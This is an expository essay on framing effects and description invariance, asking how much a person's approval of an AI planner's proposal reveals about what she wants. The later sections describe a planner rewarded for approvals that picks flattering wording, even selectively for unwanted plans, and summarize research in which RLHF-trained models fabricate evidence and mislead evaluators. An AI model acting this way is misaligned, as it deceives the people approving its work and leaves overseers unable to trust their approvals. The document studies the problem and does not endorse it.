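# Description invariance as a test of whether human approval carries information

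## The principle that equivalent descriptions should get the same choice

Description invariance is the principle of rational choice that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. Someone who picks an option under one description should pick it again when the options are reworded without changing their meaning. Economists and psychologists have mostly used the principle to study whether people are rational. It can also serve as a check on whether a person's approval of a plan is good evidence that the person wants what the plan does.

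Suppose a hospital wants to move 10,000 patient records to a new computer system. An AI planner proposes a plan in which 9,700 records transfer automatically and staff type in the other 300. The planner needs approval from the head of the records office, and its short proposal to her could say either "9,700 records transfer automatically" or "300 records must be re-entered by hand". If she knows the total and that every record is moved in one of these two ways, she can work out either sentence from the other by subtraction.

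The head of records is the *approver*, the person who says yes or no. The planner is the *presenter*, which writes the description she reads, though in another office a person might do this. The *observer* is anyone who later treats her answer as evidence of what she wants, such as an auditor or an engineer collecting examples of plans that hospital staff accept. The plan's *content* is what it does, including its outcomes, risks and costs. Each of the two sentences is a *wording*, or frame.

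Suppose she says yes to the first sentence and would have said no to the second. Both sentences have the same content, so the wording alone made the difference. Psychologists call this a *framing effect*. An observer who sees only "approved" in a log can't detect it.

### Extensionality and invariance

Theories of choice relied on the principle long before anyone tested it. In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics* (his presidential address to the Western Economic Association, printed in *Economic Inquiry* in 1982), the economist Kenneth Arrow (1981) called it "extensionality", a term he took from logicians. He thought it so elementary that economists hardly notice it. On this view, a person's choice depends on which options are available, not on how someone describes them. Arrow's example was a shopper's budget. For instance, a shopper with $100 can buy 50 loaves of bread at $2 each.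 If the shopper's income and every price double, the shopper has $200 and can still buy 50 loaves, now at $4 each. Income and prices only describe which baskets of goods the shopper can afford, and those baskets haven't changed, so economists take it as an axiom that the shopper will buy the same one.

Arrow drew his doubts about the axiom from two psychologists, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Their own fullest statement came five years later. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, listed four assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, in which a chooser weights the value of each outcome by its probability. They ranked the four by how hard it is to give them up:

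- *Cancellation*: ignore any state of the world in which all the options give the same result.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Dominance*: choose an option that is better in one state and at least as good in all the others.
- *Invariance*: the preference between options should not depend on their description.

Many theorists had already abandoned cancellation, and a few had abandoned transitivity, to keep a single theory of both how people should choose and how they do, but nobody had abandoned invariance. Most models cannot express a violation of invariance, because they represent an option as a set of outcomes with probabilities and leave out how it is worded. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that invariance and dominance are "normatively essential but descriptively invalid". A theory of how people should choose needs both principles, but people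 often violate them, so no single theory can also describe how people actually choose.

Their definition of equivalence is worth having exactly. Two descriptions count as the same problem if the decision maker, on reflection, would see them as the same problem, and the choice should then match even when she has not stopped to reflect. That makes the approver's own considered view the standard. (It also leaves a good deal open, and what "equivalent" should mean is a dispute of its own.)

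People would always meet this requirement if they translated every description into a standard form before judging it. The head of records, for example, might turn any proposal she gets into two columns, automatic and by hand, and look only at the columns. Vision does something similar automatically, so a white circle still looks white and round from an angle in dim light. So does much of language, where listeners quickly forget the exact sentence but keep its meaning. Tversky and Kahneman found that people don't do this automatically when they choose, and mostly judge the options in the form in which they arrive.

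### The disease problem

The best-known demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). In a classroom questionnaire, students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia read that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes against it. One group's questionnaire described the outcomes as lives saved, and a separate group's described them as lives lost.

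| Wording | Sure option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 that no one will: 28% |
| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 people will die: 22% chose it | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that 600 people will: 78% |

If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, so the two sure options are the same programme. The two risky options are also the same. Yet the share choosing the sure programme fell from 72% to 22% when the outcomes were described as deaths instead of lives saved. The same reversal appeared among university faculty and physicians.

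They explained the reversal with prospect theory, which they had published in 1979. On this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss counts for a little less than the one before. The word "saved" encourages readers to start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, while "die" encourages them to start from no deaths and count deaths as losses. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that felt value grows roughly as the size of the outcome raised to the power 0.88. Leaving out the theory's separate adjustment of probabilities, saving 200 people then has (1/3)^0.88, or about 38%, of the value of saving 600, while a one-third chance of saving 600 has only 33% of it, so people prefer the sure option. For losses, 400 deaths feel (2/3)^0.88, or about 70%, as bad as 600, while a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths feels 67% as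 bad, so people prefer the gamble. With a power of exactly 1, the two options would be equal in both comparisons, and this calculation would predict no preference under either wording.

A second experiment is closer to a decision made in hospitals. Barbara McNeil and colleagues gave people statistics on two treatments for lung cancer. In the survival wording, 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the post-operative period, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years; with radiation the figures are 100, 77 and 22. The mortality wording gave the same statistics as deaths: 10, 32 and 66 for surgery, and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% preferred radiation in the survival wording and 44% in the mortality wording. Physicians in the study also changed their choices, although they could easily convert survival rates into death rates. By Arrow's account, the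 share of them choosing surgery dropped from 84% in the survival wording to 50% in the mortality wording.

### What belongs under the name

Both experiments use *risky-choice framing*, in which two options differ in how risky they are and the wording presents their outcomes as gains or as losses. The simpler *attribute framing* describes one feature of one thing favourably or unfavourably, as when a label on ground beef reads "85% lean" or "15% fat". Researchers usually measure its effect by a difference in ratings; *Extending decision making competence to special populations*, for instance, used a scale from one to six. The patient-records plan is a case of attribute framing because the two sentences describe one feature of a single plan, the split between automatic and manual work. The plan involves no gamble, so prospect theory's account of risk does not apply to it directly. The usual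 explanation for attribute framing is that favourable words bring favourable associations to mind.

The label "framing" has spread beyond these cases. Jullien, in *All Frames Created Equal Are Not Identical*, traces some of the confusion about the term to its origin. Kahneman came to regret that he and Tversky had used one word both for the text people read and for the interpretation they build from it. The presenter controls only the text. Jullien also takes up the psychologist Deborah Frisch's distinction between strict framing, which redescribes the same situation, and loose framing, where two problems are the same only if one accepts a convention of economic theory. In a loose case, one group receives 1,000 euros and chooses between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more; another group receives 2,000 euros and chooses between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000.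 Both groups are choosing between ending up with 1,500 euros and having an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000. But gaining 500 and losing 500 are different events, so the two problems are equivalent only for someone who cares only about final wealth. The disease problem and the patient-records plan are cases of strict framing.

Several other influences on choice are not changes of description at all, though people often mention them in the same breath:

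- *Order.* An American poll from around 1950 asked whether the United States should let in communist reporters. More people said yes if they had just answered a question about letting American reporters into communist countries. The question kept its wording, and what people had been thinking about a minute earlier was different.
- *Defaults.* If the transfer starts on Friday unless the head of records objects, her silence now has a consequence that it lacked before.
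- *The set of options.* A proposal that adds a slower plan with no manual typing gives her something new to choose.

Each of these changes something besides the words, so a changed answer does not break description invariance, though an observer may have good reason to be troubled by any of them.

### Size and replication

The effect in the disease problem has shrunk when other laboratories repeated the study but, unlike some famous findings in psychology, it has not vanished. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reported the Many Labs project, which tested 13 effects in 36 samples, 25 from the United States and 11 from other countries. Among the 6,271 participants who answered the disease problem, the effect was *d* = 0.60, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.67. Cohen's *d* expresses a difference between groups in units of the spread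 within them. The 1981 figure was 1.13, which corresponds to the original gap of 50 percentage points; 0.60 corresponds to a gap of about 28 points, such as 64% against 36%. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples and varied between them little more than chance would produce. It did not detectably differ between online and laboratory participants, or between samples inside and outside the United States.

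Meta-analyses, which pool many published studies, cover a wider range of problems. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis drew on more than 200 effect sizes and about 30,000 participants and found an effect of *d* = 0.31. When he and Alexandra Steiger repeated the analysis in 2018 and corrected for the tendency of journals to publish only positive results, they found an effect of 0.52, with averages between 0.16 and 0.91 for different versions of the task. Michael DeKay and colleagues studied this variation experimentally in *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies* (2022). They ran many tiny studies that varied the subject matter, stakes, probabilities and layout, and the gap between wordings averaged about 26 points. *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* describes an inverted U, with smaller effects at probabilities such as 0.01 and 0.99 than at moderate ones.

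In the original problem, "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, while the risky option gives both of its outcomes. Kühberger and Carmen Tanner reported in 2010 that the effect disappeared when the sure option was also complete. Newer evidence partly contradicts this. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, attributed some of the effect to differences in which outcomes, good or bad, the descriptions mention. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, replicated their results with a sample of 1,697 people matched to US census data, 477 of whom chose between completely described options. Fuller descriptions change the size of the effect and sometimes its direction, but they don't eliminate it. Giving both numbers probably helps, but a planner's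 wording can still influence the choice.

The evidence is thinner for attribute framing, the type used in the patient-records plan. One meta-analysis of 25 studies on food found a large effect on people's attitudes (*d* = 0.82) and almost none on what they intended to do (0.05). An approval is both an opinion and a decision, so it is hard to say which result applies. The closest match in Many Labs to an approver's yes or no is a survey question from 1941. That year, 62% of Americans said no when a pollster asked whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues found a far larger effect than the original, *d* = 1.96 against 0.65, and it varied a good deal between samples. Declining to allow a speech is arguably milder than forbidding it, though, so the two questions may not be equivalent. None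 of these figures can replace a measurement in the records office itself.

### From the chooser to the recorded choice

In nearly all of this work, researchers study the chooser and count a framing effect as evidence against her rationality or against a theory that assumes it. Research on moral judgment has already used framing effects to assess how well judgments serve as evidence. Many philosophers treat people's moral judgments as evidence about what is right, and that evidence is weaker if a judgment changes when only the wording does. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, found a moderate effect (*d* = 0.50, and somewhat less after correction for publication bias).

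The same reasoning applies to an approval. The observer of the records office is using a logged yes to judge whether its head accepts a plan that leaves 300 records for her staff to type in. The planner could have told her that "9,700 records transfer automatically" or that "300 records must be re-entered by hand". If she would have said yes to either description, the planner's choice between them did not produce her approval. If she would have said yes to the first and no to the second, the log records only her answer to the description the planner chose. The observer doesn't need to settle whether answering that way would be unreasonable, which is disputed.

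## How much an approval tells an observer

Few approvers are like a head of records who always says yes to one sentence and no to the other. More often, favourable wording and actually wanting the plan each make a yes more likely but not certain. If the question is set up carefully, an observer who finds "approved" in the log can use probability theory to calculate how much the word reflects each influence.

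### Three variables

- *V* is whether the approver would want the plan if she had full information and time to reflect.
- *W* is the wording she saw, here either favourable ("9,700 records transfer automatically") or unfavourable ("300 records must be re-entered by hand").
- *A* is her answer, yes or no.

The observer sees A, sometimes sees W, and never sees V. Researchers who train AI systems on human judgments use a hidden variable like V. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) assumes an unobservable ideal preference that people's stated preferences only approximate.

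V presupposes that the approver already has a settled preference. Some behavioural economists doubt that people generally have one. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022) cites findings that people construct their preferences when they face a choice. V is undefined for an approver who does this, and the calculations below do not apply to her.

V can differ from the quality of the plan, though the two are easy to confuse. The transfer might be cheap and safe, but the head of records might still not want it, because her staff can't spare a week for typing. Or the transfer might be bad for the hospital, but she might want it because it takes work off her own department. An auditor who asks whether the transfer is safe uses her yes as evidence of quality, while an engineer collecting examples of accepted plans uses it as evidence of V. Her yes is also evidence of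 W, since it makes it more likely that she read the flattering sentence. It can be good evidence for one of these purposes and poor evidence for another.

### From an approval to a probability

Suppose the planner puts 1,000 plans to the head of records, and on reflection she would want 500 of them. (All numbers here are invented.) In the favourable wording, she approves 90% of the plans she wants and 70% of those she doesn't. She therefore approves 450 + 350 = 800 plans, of which she wants 450. An approval in this wording raises the chance that she wants the plan from 50% to 56%.

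In the unfavourable wording, she approves 60% of wanted plans and 20% of unwanted ones. She gives only 300 + 100 = 400 approvals, but 300 of them are for wanted plans, so an approval raises the chance that a plan is wanted from 50% to 75%.

Bayes' rule does the same thing without counting plans. It works with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 75% chance is odds of 3:

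odds that she wants the plan, after a yes = odds before × P(yes | wanted) / P(yes | unwanted)

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an approval is when she wants the plan than when she does not. It is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, for the favourable wording and 0.6/0.2, or 3, for the unfavourable wording. A ratio of 1 would mean that an approval is equally probable either way, so it should not change the observer's mind.

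Often the observer doesn't know which sentence the approver read. If the planner chose the sentence for each plan by tossing a coin and kept no record, the approver's rates are the averages of the two cases, 75% for wanted plans and 45% for unwanted ones.

| Wording | Yes to wanted plans | Yes to unwanted plans | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Chance she wants it after a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
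| Favourable | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 56% | 25% |
| Unfavourable | 60% | 20% | 3.00 | 75% | 33% |
| Coin toss, not recorded | 75% | 45% | 1.67 | 62.5% | 31% |

The likelihood ratio is a better summary of the approval than the final probability, because it doesn't depend on how many of the planner's plans are good. If the head of records wanted only one plan in ten, the odds before her answer would be 1/9. Her approval would raise the chance that she wanted the plan to 12.5% under the favourable wording and 25% under the unfavourable wording, but the likelihood ratios would still be 1.29 and 3. An observer who applies the table's 75% in an office where most proposals are bad will be badly overconfident.

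### Answers that go against the wording

Why is the approval worth more when the sentence was unflattering? Suppose that her answer to each plan in each wording is fixed, and that the favourable wording never turns a yes into a no. Her 1,000 plans then fall into three groups:

| Her answers | Wanted plans | Unwanted plans | Share she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in both wordings | 300 | 100 | 75% |
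| Yes only in the favourable wording | 150 | 250 | 37.5% |
| No in both wordings | 50 | 150 | 25% |

An approval in the unfavourable wording can only come from the top row. An approval in the favourable wording can come from the top or the middle row, and the observer can't tell which. Learning that a plan belongs in the middle row should lower the observer's estimate from 50% to 37.5%, even though the plan was approved.

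Economists have used this reasoning to recover people's preferences from choices that framing affects. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, consider large groups of people who each make one choice under one frame. They use "frame" broadly, to include defaults and the order of options. If the frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction, a condition they call *frame monotonicity*, then anyone who chooses against it would have made the same choice under the other frame. For example, a customer who refuses to share her data when sharing is the default would also have refused if she had needed to opt in.

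Goldin and Reck then assume that a choice that stays the same across frames reflects what the person prefers. Under that assumption, every plan in the top row is wanted, but in this example a quarter are unwanted. They say the assumption fails when people make the same mistake under every frame. The head of records might not know that the 300 records belong to patients with surgery next week. Neither wording mentions this, so she could approve the plan in either one and regret it.

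Refusals, like approvals, are stronger evidence when the wording made the opposite answer more likely. If she says no to the favourable wording, the chance that she wants the plan falls to 25%, compared with 33% if she says no to the unfavourable wording.

This is a tendency, and it depends on her approval rates. The likelihood ratio falls because going from the unfavourable to the favourable wording multiplies her approvals of unwanted plans by 3.5 and her approvals of wanted plans by only 1.5. There is some reason to expect this, since an approver who already accepts 60% of what she wants has little room to accept more. But if the unfavourable wording were so full of technical detail that she stopped reading and approved 20% of everything, an approval in that wording would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the favourable wording would be more informative.

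### Measuring the information in bits

Each likelihood ratio describes a single answer. Comparing how much her answers reveal about V with how much they reveal about W is easier with one number for each, averaged over yeses and noes. Claude Shannon introduced the measure in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the paper that founded information theory.

The unit is the *bit*. As Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, explain it, an observer gains one bit each time a piece of news rules out half of the remaining probability. Learning that something with probability p has happened therefore gives log2(1/p) bits, so rarer events give more. The average over all the possible outcomes is the *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the observer is. For a yes-or-no question where yes has probability p,

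H(p) = p × log2(1/p) + (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p))

The entropy of a yes-or-no question is highest, at 1 bit, when each answer has a 50% probability. It falls to 0.811 bits when one answer has a 75% probability, and to zero when one answer is certain. *Mutual information* is the entropy of one variable minus the average entropy that remains after learning the other. It is zero when the two variables are independent, and it is symmetric, so her answers and V carry the same amount of information about each other.

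With random wording, she approves 75% of wanted plans and refuses 55% of unwanted ones, so her answer matches V 65% of the time. That percentage is a poor measure of how much information her answer carries, because a coin flip would match V half the time and carry none. Shannon made this point about a noisy channel that sends 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong. The channel transmits information at 919 bits a second, not 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong.

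The same subtraction works for the head of records when a coin chooses the wording and nobody records which wording it chose. Before she answers, the observer's uncertainty about V is 1 bit. She says yes 60% of the time, and the chance that she wants the plan is then 62.5%, with an entropy of 0.954 bits. She says no 40% of the time, and the chance is then 31.25%, with an entropy of 0.896 bits. The average entropy after her answer is 0.6 × 0.954 + 0.4 × 0.896 = 0.931 bits, so her answer carries 1 − 0.931 = 0.069 bits of information about what she wants.

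The uncertainty about the wording also starts at 1 bit. She says yes to 80% of the plans in the favourable wording and 40% in the unfavourable one. The chance that she read the favourable wording is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%, after a yes and 25% after a no. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.6 × 0.918 + 0.4 × 0.811 = 0.875 bits, so her answer carries 0.125 bits about the wording.

So the head of records' answer gives the observer about 1.8 times as much information about which sentence the planner used as about whether she wants the plan, which is what the observer opened the log to learn.

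Recording which sentence she read raises the average information her answer gives the observer about V by about a quarter, from 0.069 to 0.086 bits, and requires only one more column in the log. When the observer knows which sentence she read, her answer carries 0.047 bits if it was the favourable one and 0.125 bits if it was the unfavourable one. The second value matches the figure for the wording only because of the rates chosen here.

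There is also an exact limit on how much her answers can reveal. A yes or no has at most 1 bit of entropy. When a coin picks the wording independently of V, the information about V and the information about W have to fit into that bit together. If the wording decided every answer, her answers would carry 1 bit about the wording and nothing about what she wants. This is the basic reason a framing effect should worry an observer. In the example the limit is far from binding. Her answers have 0.971 bits of entropy, V and W together account for only 0.210, and the other 0.761 come from things like her mood or how carefully she read. A small framing effect therefore doesn't show that approvals carry much information about V. (An approver who says yes to everything has no framing effect at all, and her answers carry zero bits.)

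AI researchers have used mutual information in this way before. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) measures how much watching a simulated agent act reduces uncertainty about whether it prefers apples or bananas. In one setting, the noise is so great that the agent's actions don't affect what it gets, and the actions of an agent that already knows this reveal nothing about its preference. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* chooses the rules for labelling an AI's answers to maximise the mutual information between the labels and the hidden preference.

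An observer in a real records office can measure only one of the two quantities. The 0.125 bits about the wording are calculated from two approval rates, 80% and 40%, and anyone who randomises the sentences and keeps a log can estimate both. The 0.069 bits about V depend on how those rates split between wanted and unwanted plans, and the log does not record which plans the approver wanted. An approver who accepted 80% of all plans in the favourable wording and 40% in the unfavourable one, whether she wanted them or not, would produce the same two rates, but her answers would carry no information about V.

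Inferring preferences from choices therefore requires an assumption about how the approver decides. Benkert and Netzer (2018), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, study this problem for a government that wants to choose the frame that leads people to the best choices. They work out which kinds of behavioural model allow the government to identify that frame from the choices people make under different frames.

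### When the presenter chooses the words

So far, the wording has depended on a coin toss. A planner that earns credit for each approval has a reason to use the favourable sentence every time. If it does, its approval rate rises from 60% to 80%, but each answer gives less information about what the head of records wants, 0.047 bits instead of 0.069. For every 1,000 plans, the planner gets 200 more approvals than with the coin toss, and 125 of those are for plans she doesn't want.

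The average of 0.047 bits overstates how much an approval tells an observer, because it includes her refusals. In the favourable wording, a refusal moves the chance from 50% to 25% and removes 0.189 bits of uncertainty, while an approval moves it to 56% and removes only 0.011 bits. An approval in the unfavourable wording would have removed 0.189 bits, about 17 times as much. A manager who judges the planner by its approval rate will see an improvement just as the approvals become nearly worthless as evidence. The manager can't detect a framing effect from the log either, because the wording never varies and there is no other wording to compare it with.

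(Always using the unfavourable sentence would make approvals more informative, but it isn't free. She would then refuse 200 of the 500 plans she wants, against 50 in the favourable wording.)

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, find a related pattern in a model of people who know that others will judge them by their actions. These people differ in how they would act if nobody were judging and in how easily they can inflate their actions. As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about their ability to inflate and less about how they would naturally have acted. The result doesn't carry over directly, because one person has both traits in the model, whereas here the approver has the preference and the presenter has the skill. Still, it suggests that when a planner's rewards depend on approvals, those approvals will reveal more about the planner's skill at presenting and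 less about what the approver prefers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that approvals can lose value when an AI system is trained to win them, although the evidence concerns the quality of the work rather than the approver's preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or an automatic stand-in for them, rate highly. The researchers used it to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer, or ten to judge a program, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after this training. The researchers had the correct answers and full sets of tests for the programs, so they could check whether approved work was correct, which an observer normally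 cannot do.

After the training, the share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that was correct barely changed. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that they approved, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after the training. Wen and colleagues do not report likelihood ratios, but even if evaluators approved every correct output, the ratio could be at most 1 divided by the share of wrong outputs they approved.

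| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs approved, before | After | Highest possible likelihood ratio, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4 | 2.1 |

For the general chatbot ratings, if an answer had a 50% chance of being right, an evaluator's approval could have raised that chance to at most 68% before the training and 59% afterwards. The evaluators worked at least as hard after the training. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests afterwards. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for correctness, the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

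The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers, fabricated more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. These aren't framing effects in the strict sense, because the content changed along with the wording. A planner that could only choose between two true sentences about the 300 records would have much less scope to influence the approver. But the likelihood ratio falls in both cases because the presenter gets more approvals for things that don't deserve them and few extra for things that do.

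A presenter can do more damage by choosing the wording plan by plan. Suppose the planner can guess which plans the head of records would dislike, and uses the favourable sentence only for those, since the others need less help. She then approves 60% of the plans she wants and 70% of those she doesn't. The likelihood ratio drops below 1, to 0.86, so an approval lowers the chance that she wants the plan from 50% to 46%. A planner who wanted to help her could do the opposite, using the favourable sentence for plans she would want and the unfavourable one for the rest. Her approval rates would then be 90% and 20%, and an approval would raise the chance to 82%. In both cases, she responds to each sentence as before.

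An observer who knows the planner's habit and can see the sentence does not need the head of records' answer, because the sentence alone shows whether the planner thinks she would want the plan. The head of records could work this out too. If she notices that plans described with "9,700 records transfer automatically" tend to be ones she later regrets, she can treat that description as a warning that "300 records must be re-entered by hand" does not give, even though the two sentences have the same content.

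## When two descriptions of a plan are equivalent

Once the head of records has learned to distrust "9,700 records transfer automatically", she can consistently refuse a plan in that wording even if she would have approved it in the other. This makes it harder to use the two sentences as a test. A changed answer counts as a framing effect only if the descriptions are equivalent, and researchers have judged equivalence by at least three standards: what the sentences state, what a reader can infer from the presenter's choice between them, and how a particular reader understands them.

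### Logical equivalence

Two descriptions are *logically equivalent* when each must be true if the other is. Any statement has endless equivalents. Sher and McKenzie's 2008 chapter *Framing effects and rationality* gives the example of a cup of water that is a quarter full. It is also three-quarters empty, 25% full, and twice as full as a cup that is one-eighth full.

The two sentences about patient records meet this standard only for a reader who already knows that the total is 10,000. On its own, "9,700 records transfer automatically" is also true of a plan with 12,000 records, 2,300 of which staff type in by hand. The disease problem depends on the figure of 600 in the same way. If a presenter gives the total in only one version, the two versions are not equivalent, even if both are true.

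People sometimes disagree about whether two sentences are logically equivalent. In the 1941 poll on speeches against democracy, the share of Americans who refused to allow them was 16 percentage points larger than the share who wanted to forbid them. If not allowing something is the same as forbidding it, the two shares should match. But a law can expressly permit speeches, expressly prohibit them, or ignore them. Someone who wants the law to ignore them can say no to both questions without contradiction. If everyone who wanted to forbid the speeches also refused to allow them, about 16% of the public would have said no to both. A critic can reply that the law allows whatever it doesn't forbid, so these people did contradict themselves. The two sides disagree about the meaning of "allow", which can't be settled from the percentages.

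An approval form can have the same problem. A head of records with no strong view could answer no to both "Do you approve the transfer?" and "Do you want to stop the transfer?", even though the questions seem to be opposites. It is safer to ask every approver the same question and vary only the description of the plan.

Logically equivalent sentences can also differ in meaning. The linguist Bart Geurts pointed out that someone who calls it good that 200 people are saved seems to contradict someone who calls it good that 400 die, although these are the same outcome in the disease problem. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) discuss his example in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* and doubt that it matters much. They find it unclear why a difference in meaning should justify a different choice unless it also gives the reader different information.

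### What a reader can infer from the choice of words

In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) propose calling two descriptions *information equivalent* when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's use of one rather than the other.

Sher and McKenzie argue that a reader can have reason to treat two logically equivalent descriptions, A and B, differently. They accept that whatever follows from A also follows from B, but a reader doesn't receive A on its own. The head of records learns that *the planner wrote A*, which is not logically equivalent to *the planner wrote B*.

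Their argument takes only a few lines of probability. Let A be the wording "9,700 records transfer automatically" and B the wording "300 records must be re-entered by hand". Let C be some background fact that matters to the decision, such as that 300 is fewer than a transfer of this size usually leaves for staff to type. Suppose that presenters use A more often when C is true:

P(A | C) > P(A | not C)

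By Bayes' rule,

odds of C after reading A = odds of C before × P(A | C) / P(A | not C)

The fraction is greater than 1, so reading A makes C more probable. A presenter who doesn't write A writes B, so P(B | C) = 1 − P(A | C), and B must be *less* common when C is true. The corresponding fraction for B is below 1, and reading B makes C less probable. Therefore

P(C | A) > P(C | B)

even though A and B are true in exactly the same circumstances. The argument requires only that the reader is unsure about C to begin with and that presenters sometimes use each wording. It extends to any number of wordings.

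For example, suppose a planner writes the favourable sentence in 90% of cases where 300 is fewer than usual and in 60% of cases where it isn't. (These numbers are invented.) If the head of records starts out 50% confident that 300 is fewer than usual, the favourable sentence should raise her confidence to 60% and the unfavourable one should lower it to 20%. If a planner nearly always writes the favourable sentence, that sentence is almost uninformative, but the unfavourable one is a strong warning.

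A rational reader should then respond differently to the two sentences, and a test that counted this as a failure would penalise her for paying attention. How often this happens depends on whether speakers choose their words this way and whether readers notice.

### Experiments on speakers and listeners

In 2003, Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson tested how speakers choose between equivalent descriptions and what listeners infer from the choice. Participants describing a cup with liquid at the halfway mark were more likely to call it "half empty" if it had started full than if it had started empty. Participants in the listener's role were more likely to infer that the cup had started full when they read "half empty". The same pattern appeared with medical treatments, where speakers were more likely to mention the death rate if it was higher than a comparison figure. In general, speakers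 tend to mention whichever feature exceeds some *reference point*, such as its usual or earlier level.

Words like "death" and "empty" have unpleasant associations, which could explain part of the effect. Sher and McKenzie avoided this problem by using dice. Participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with five white sides and one black side, and others had the reverse. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice so that either colour could come up often. When black and white came up three times each, 83% of people whose die was mostly white described the result as black three times out of six, compared with 36% of those whose die was mostly black. A listener who knew these rates, thought the two dice equally likely, and heard "black three out of six" could be about 70% confident that the die was mostly white.

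They also found that listeners use such clues without noticing. The experimenters gave each participant a full glass of water and an empty one. They asked some participants to pour water from one to the other and then put "a half-full cup" on a marked square, and asked others for "a half-empty cup". Either glass then fit the request, but people asked for a half-empty cup more often chose the one that had started full. Follow-up questionnaires showed that participants didn't know the experiment was about how they interpreted the phrase.

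A speaker's choice of description can also reflect an opinion. In another experiment, participants read about a research team that was either brilliant or hopeless, with the same success rate in both cases, and then described its record to a manager. They were much more likely to give the success rate rather than the failure rate when the team was brilliant. Choosing a favourable description therefore works as an implicit recommendation. If the head of records respects the planner's judgment, "9,700 records transfer automatically" could reasonably reassure her that the planner thinks well of the plan.

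None of these experiments showed that such inferences cause framing effects. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) tested whether they do by splitting a framing experiment into two parts. The 414 students read about a high-school basketball player who had "made 40% of his shots" or "missed 60% of his shots". A control group rated his value to a college team. A second group, the estimators, guessed how often a typical player scores. Each guess then went to a member of a third group, the recipients, who read it alongside *both* of the player's figures and rated him.

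| Group | Task | "Made" wording | "Missed" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Rate the player from 0 to 10 | 4.93 | 3.42 |
| Estimators | Guess the share of shots a typical player makes | 42% | 49% |
| Recipients | Rate the player, given both figures and an estimator's guess | 5.50 | 4.46 |

The recipients all read the same neutral description of the player, and the "made" and "missed" columns show only which wording their estimator had read. The gap between the columns was still about two-thirds as wide as the controls' gap, so inferences about what is typical are enough to create a framing effect.

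It is less clear whether they account for the whole effect. Relative to the spread in ratings, the recipients' effect was about half the size of the controls' (*d* = 0.40 against 0.81). The difference between the two was not statistically significant, but a real difference could easily have gone undetected in groups this small. The estimators' average guesses differed significantly only when Leong and colleagues left out eight people who had given the player's own 40% as the typical figure. The scenario also called the player's performance "quite unusual", which may have encouraged people to guess that typical players were much better or worse.

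A second experiment tested whether knowledge reduces the effect of wording. The 364 participants imagined scouting for a team in the American professional basketball league and rated a prospect described as having either made 60% of his free throws or missed 40%, a very poor record by that league's standards. They then took a six-question quiz on the league. The fitted gap between the wordings was 2.27 points on the ten-point scale for people who got every question wrong, and 0.56 for people who got every question right. When a medical treatment was described in terms of survival or death, the gap stayed at about 2.4 points regardless of basketball knowledge. In an unplanned analysis, the pattern held among women, but men showed no framing effect in the basketball scenario whatever their quiz score.

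A head of records who has overseen a dozen transfers knows whether 300 is a lot, so she has less to infer from the planner's choice of sentence than a new deputy would. The explanation based on favourable associations doesn't predict that this difference in knowledge matters. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) fault traditional accounts of framing for neglecting such inferences entirely.

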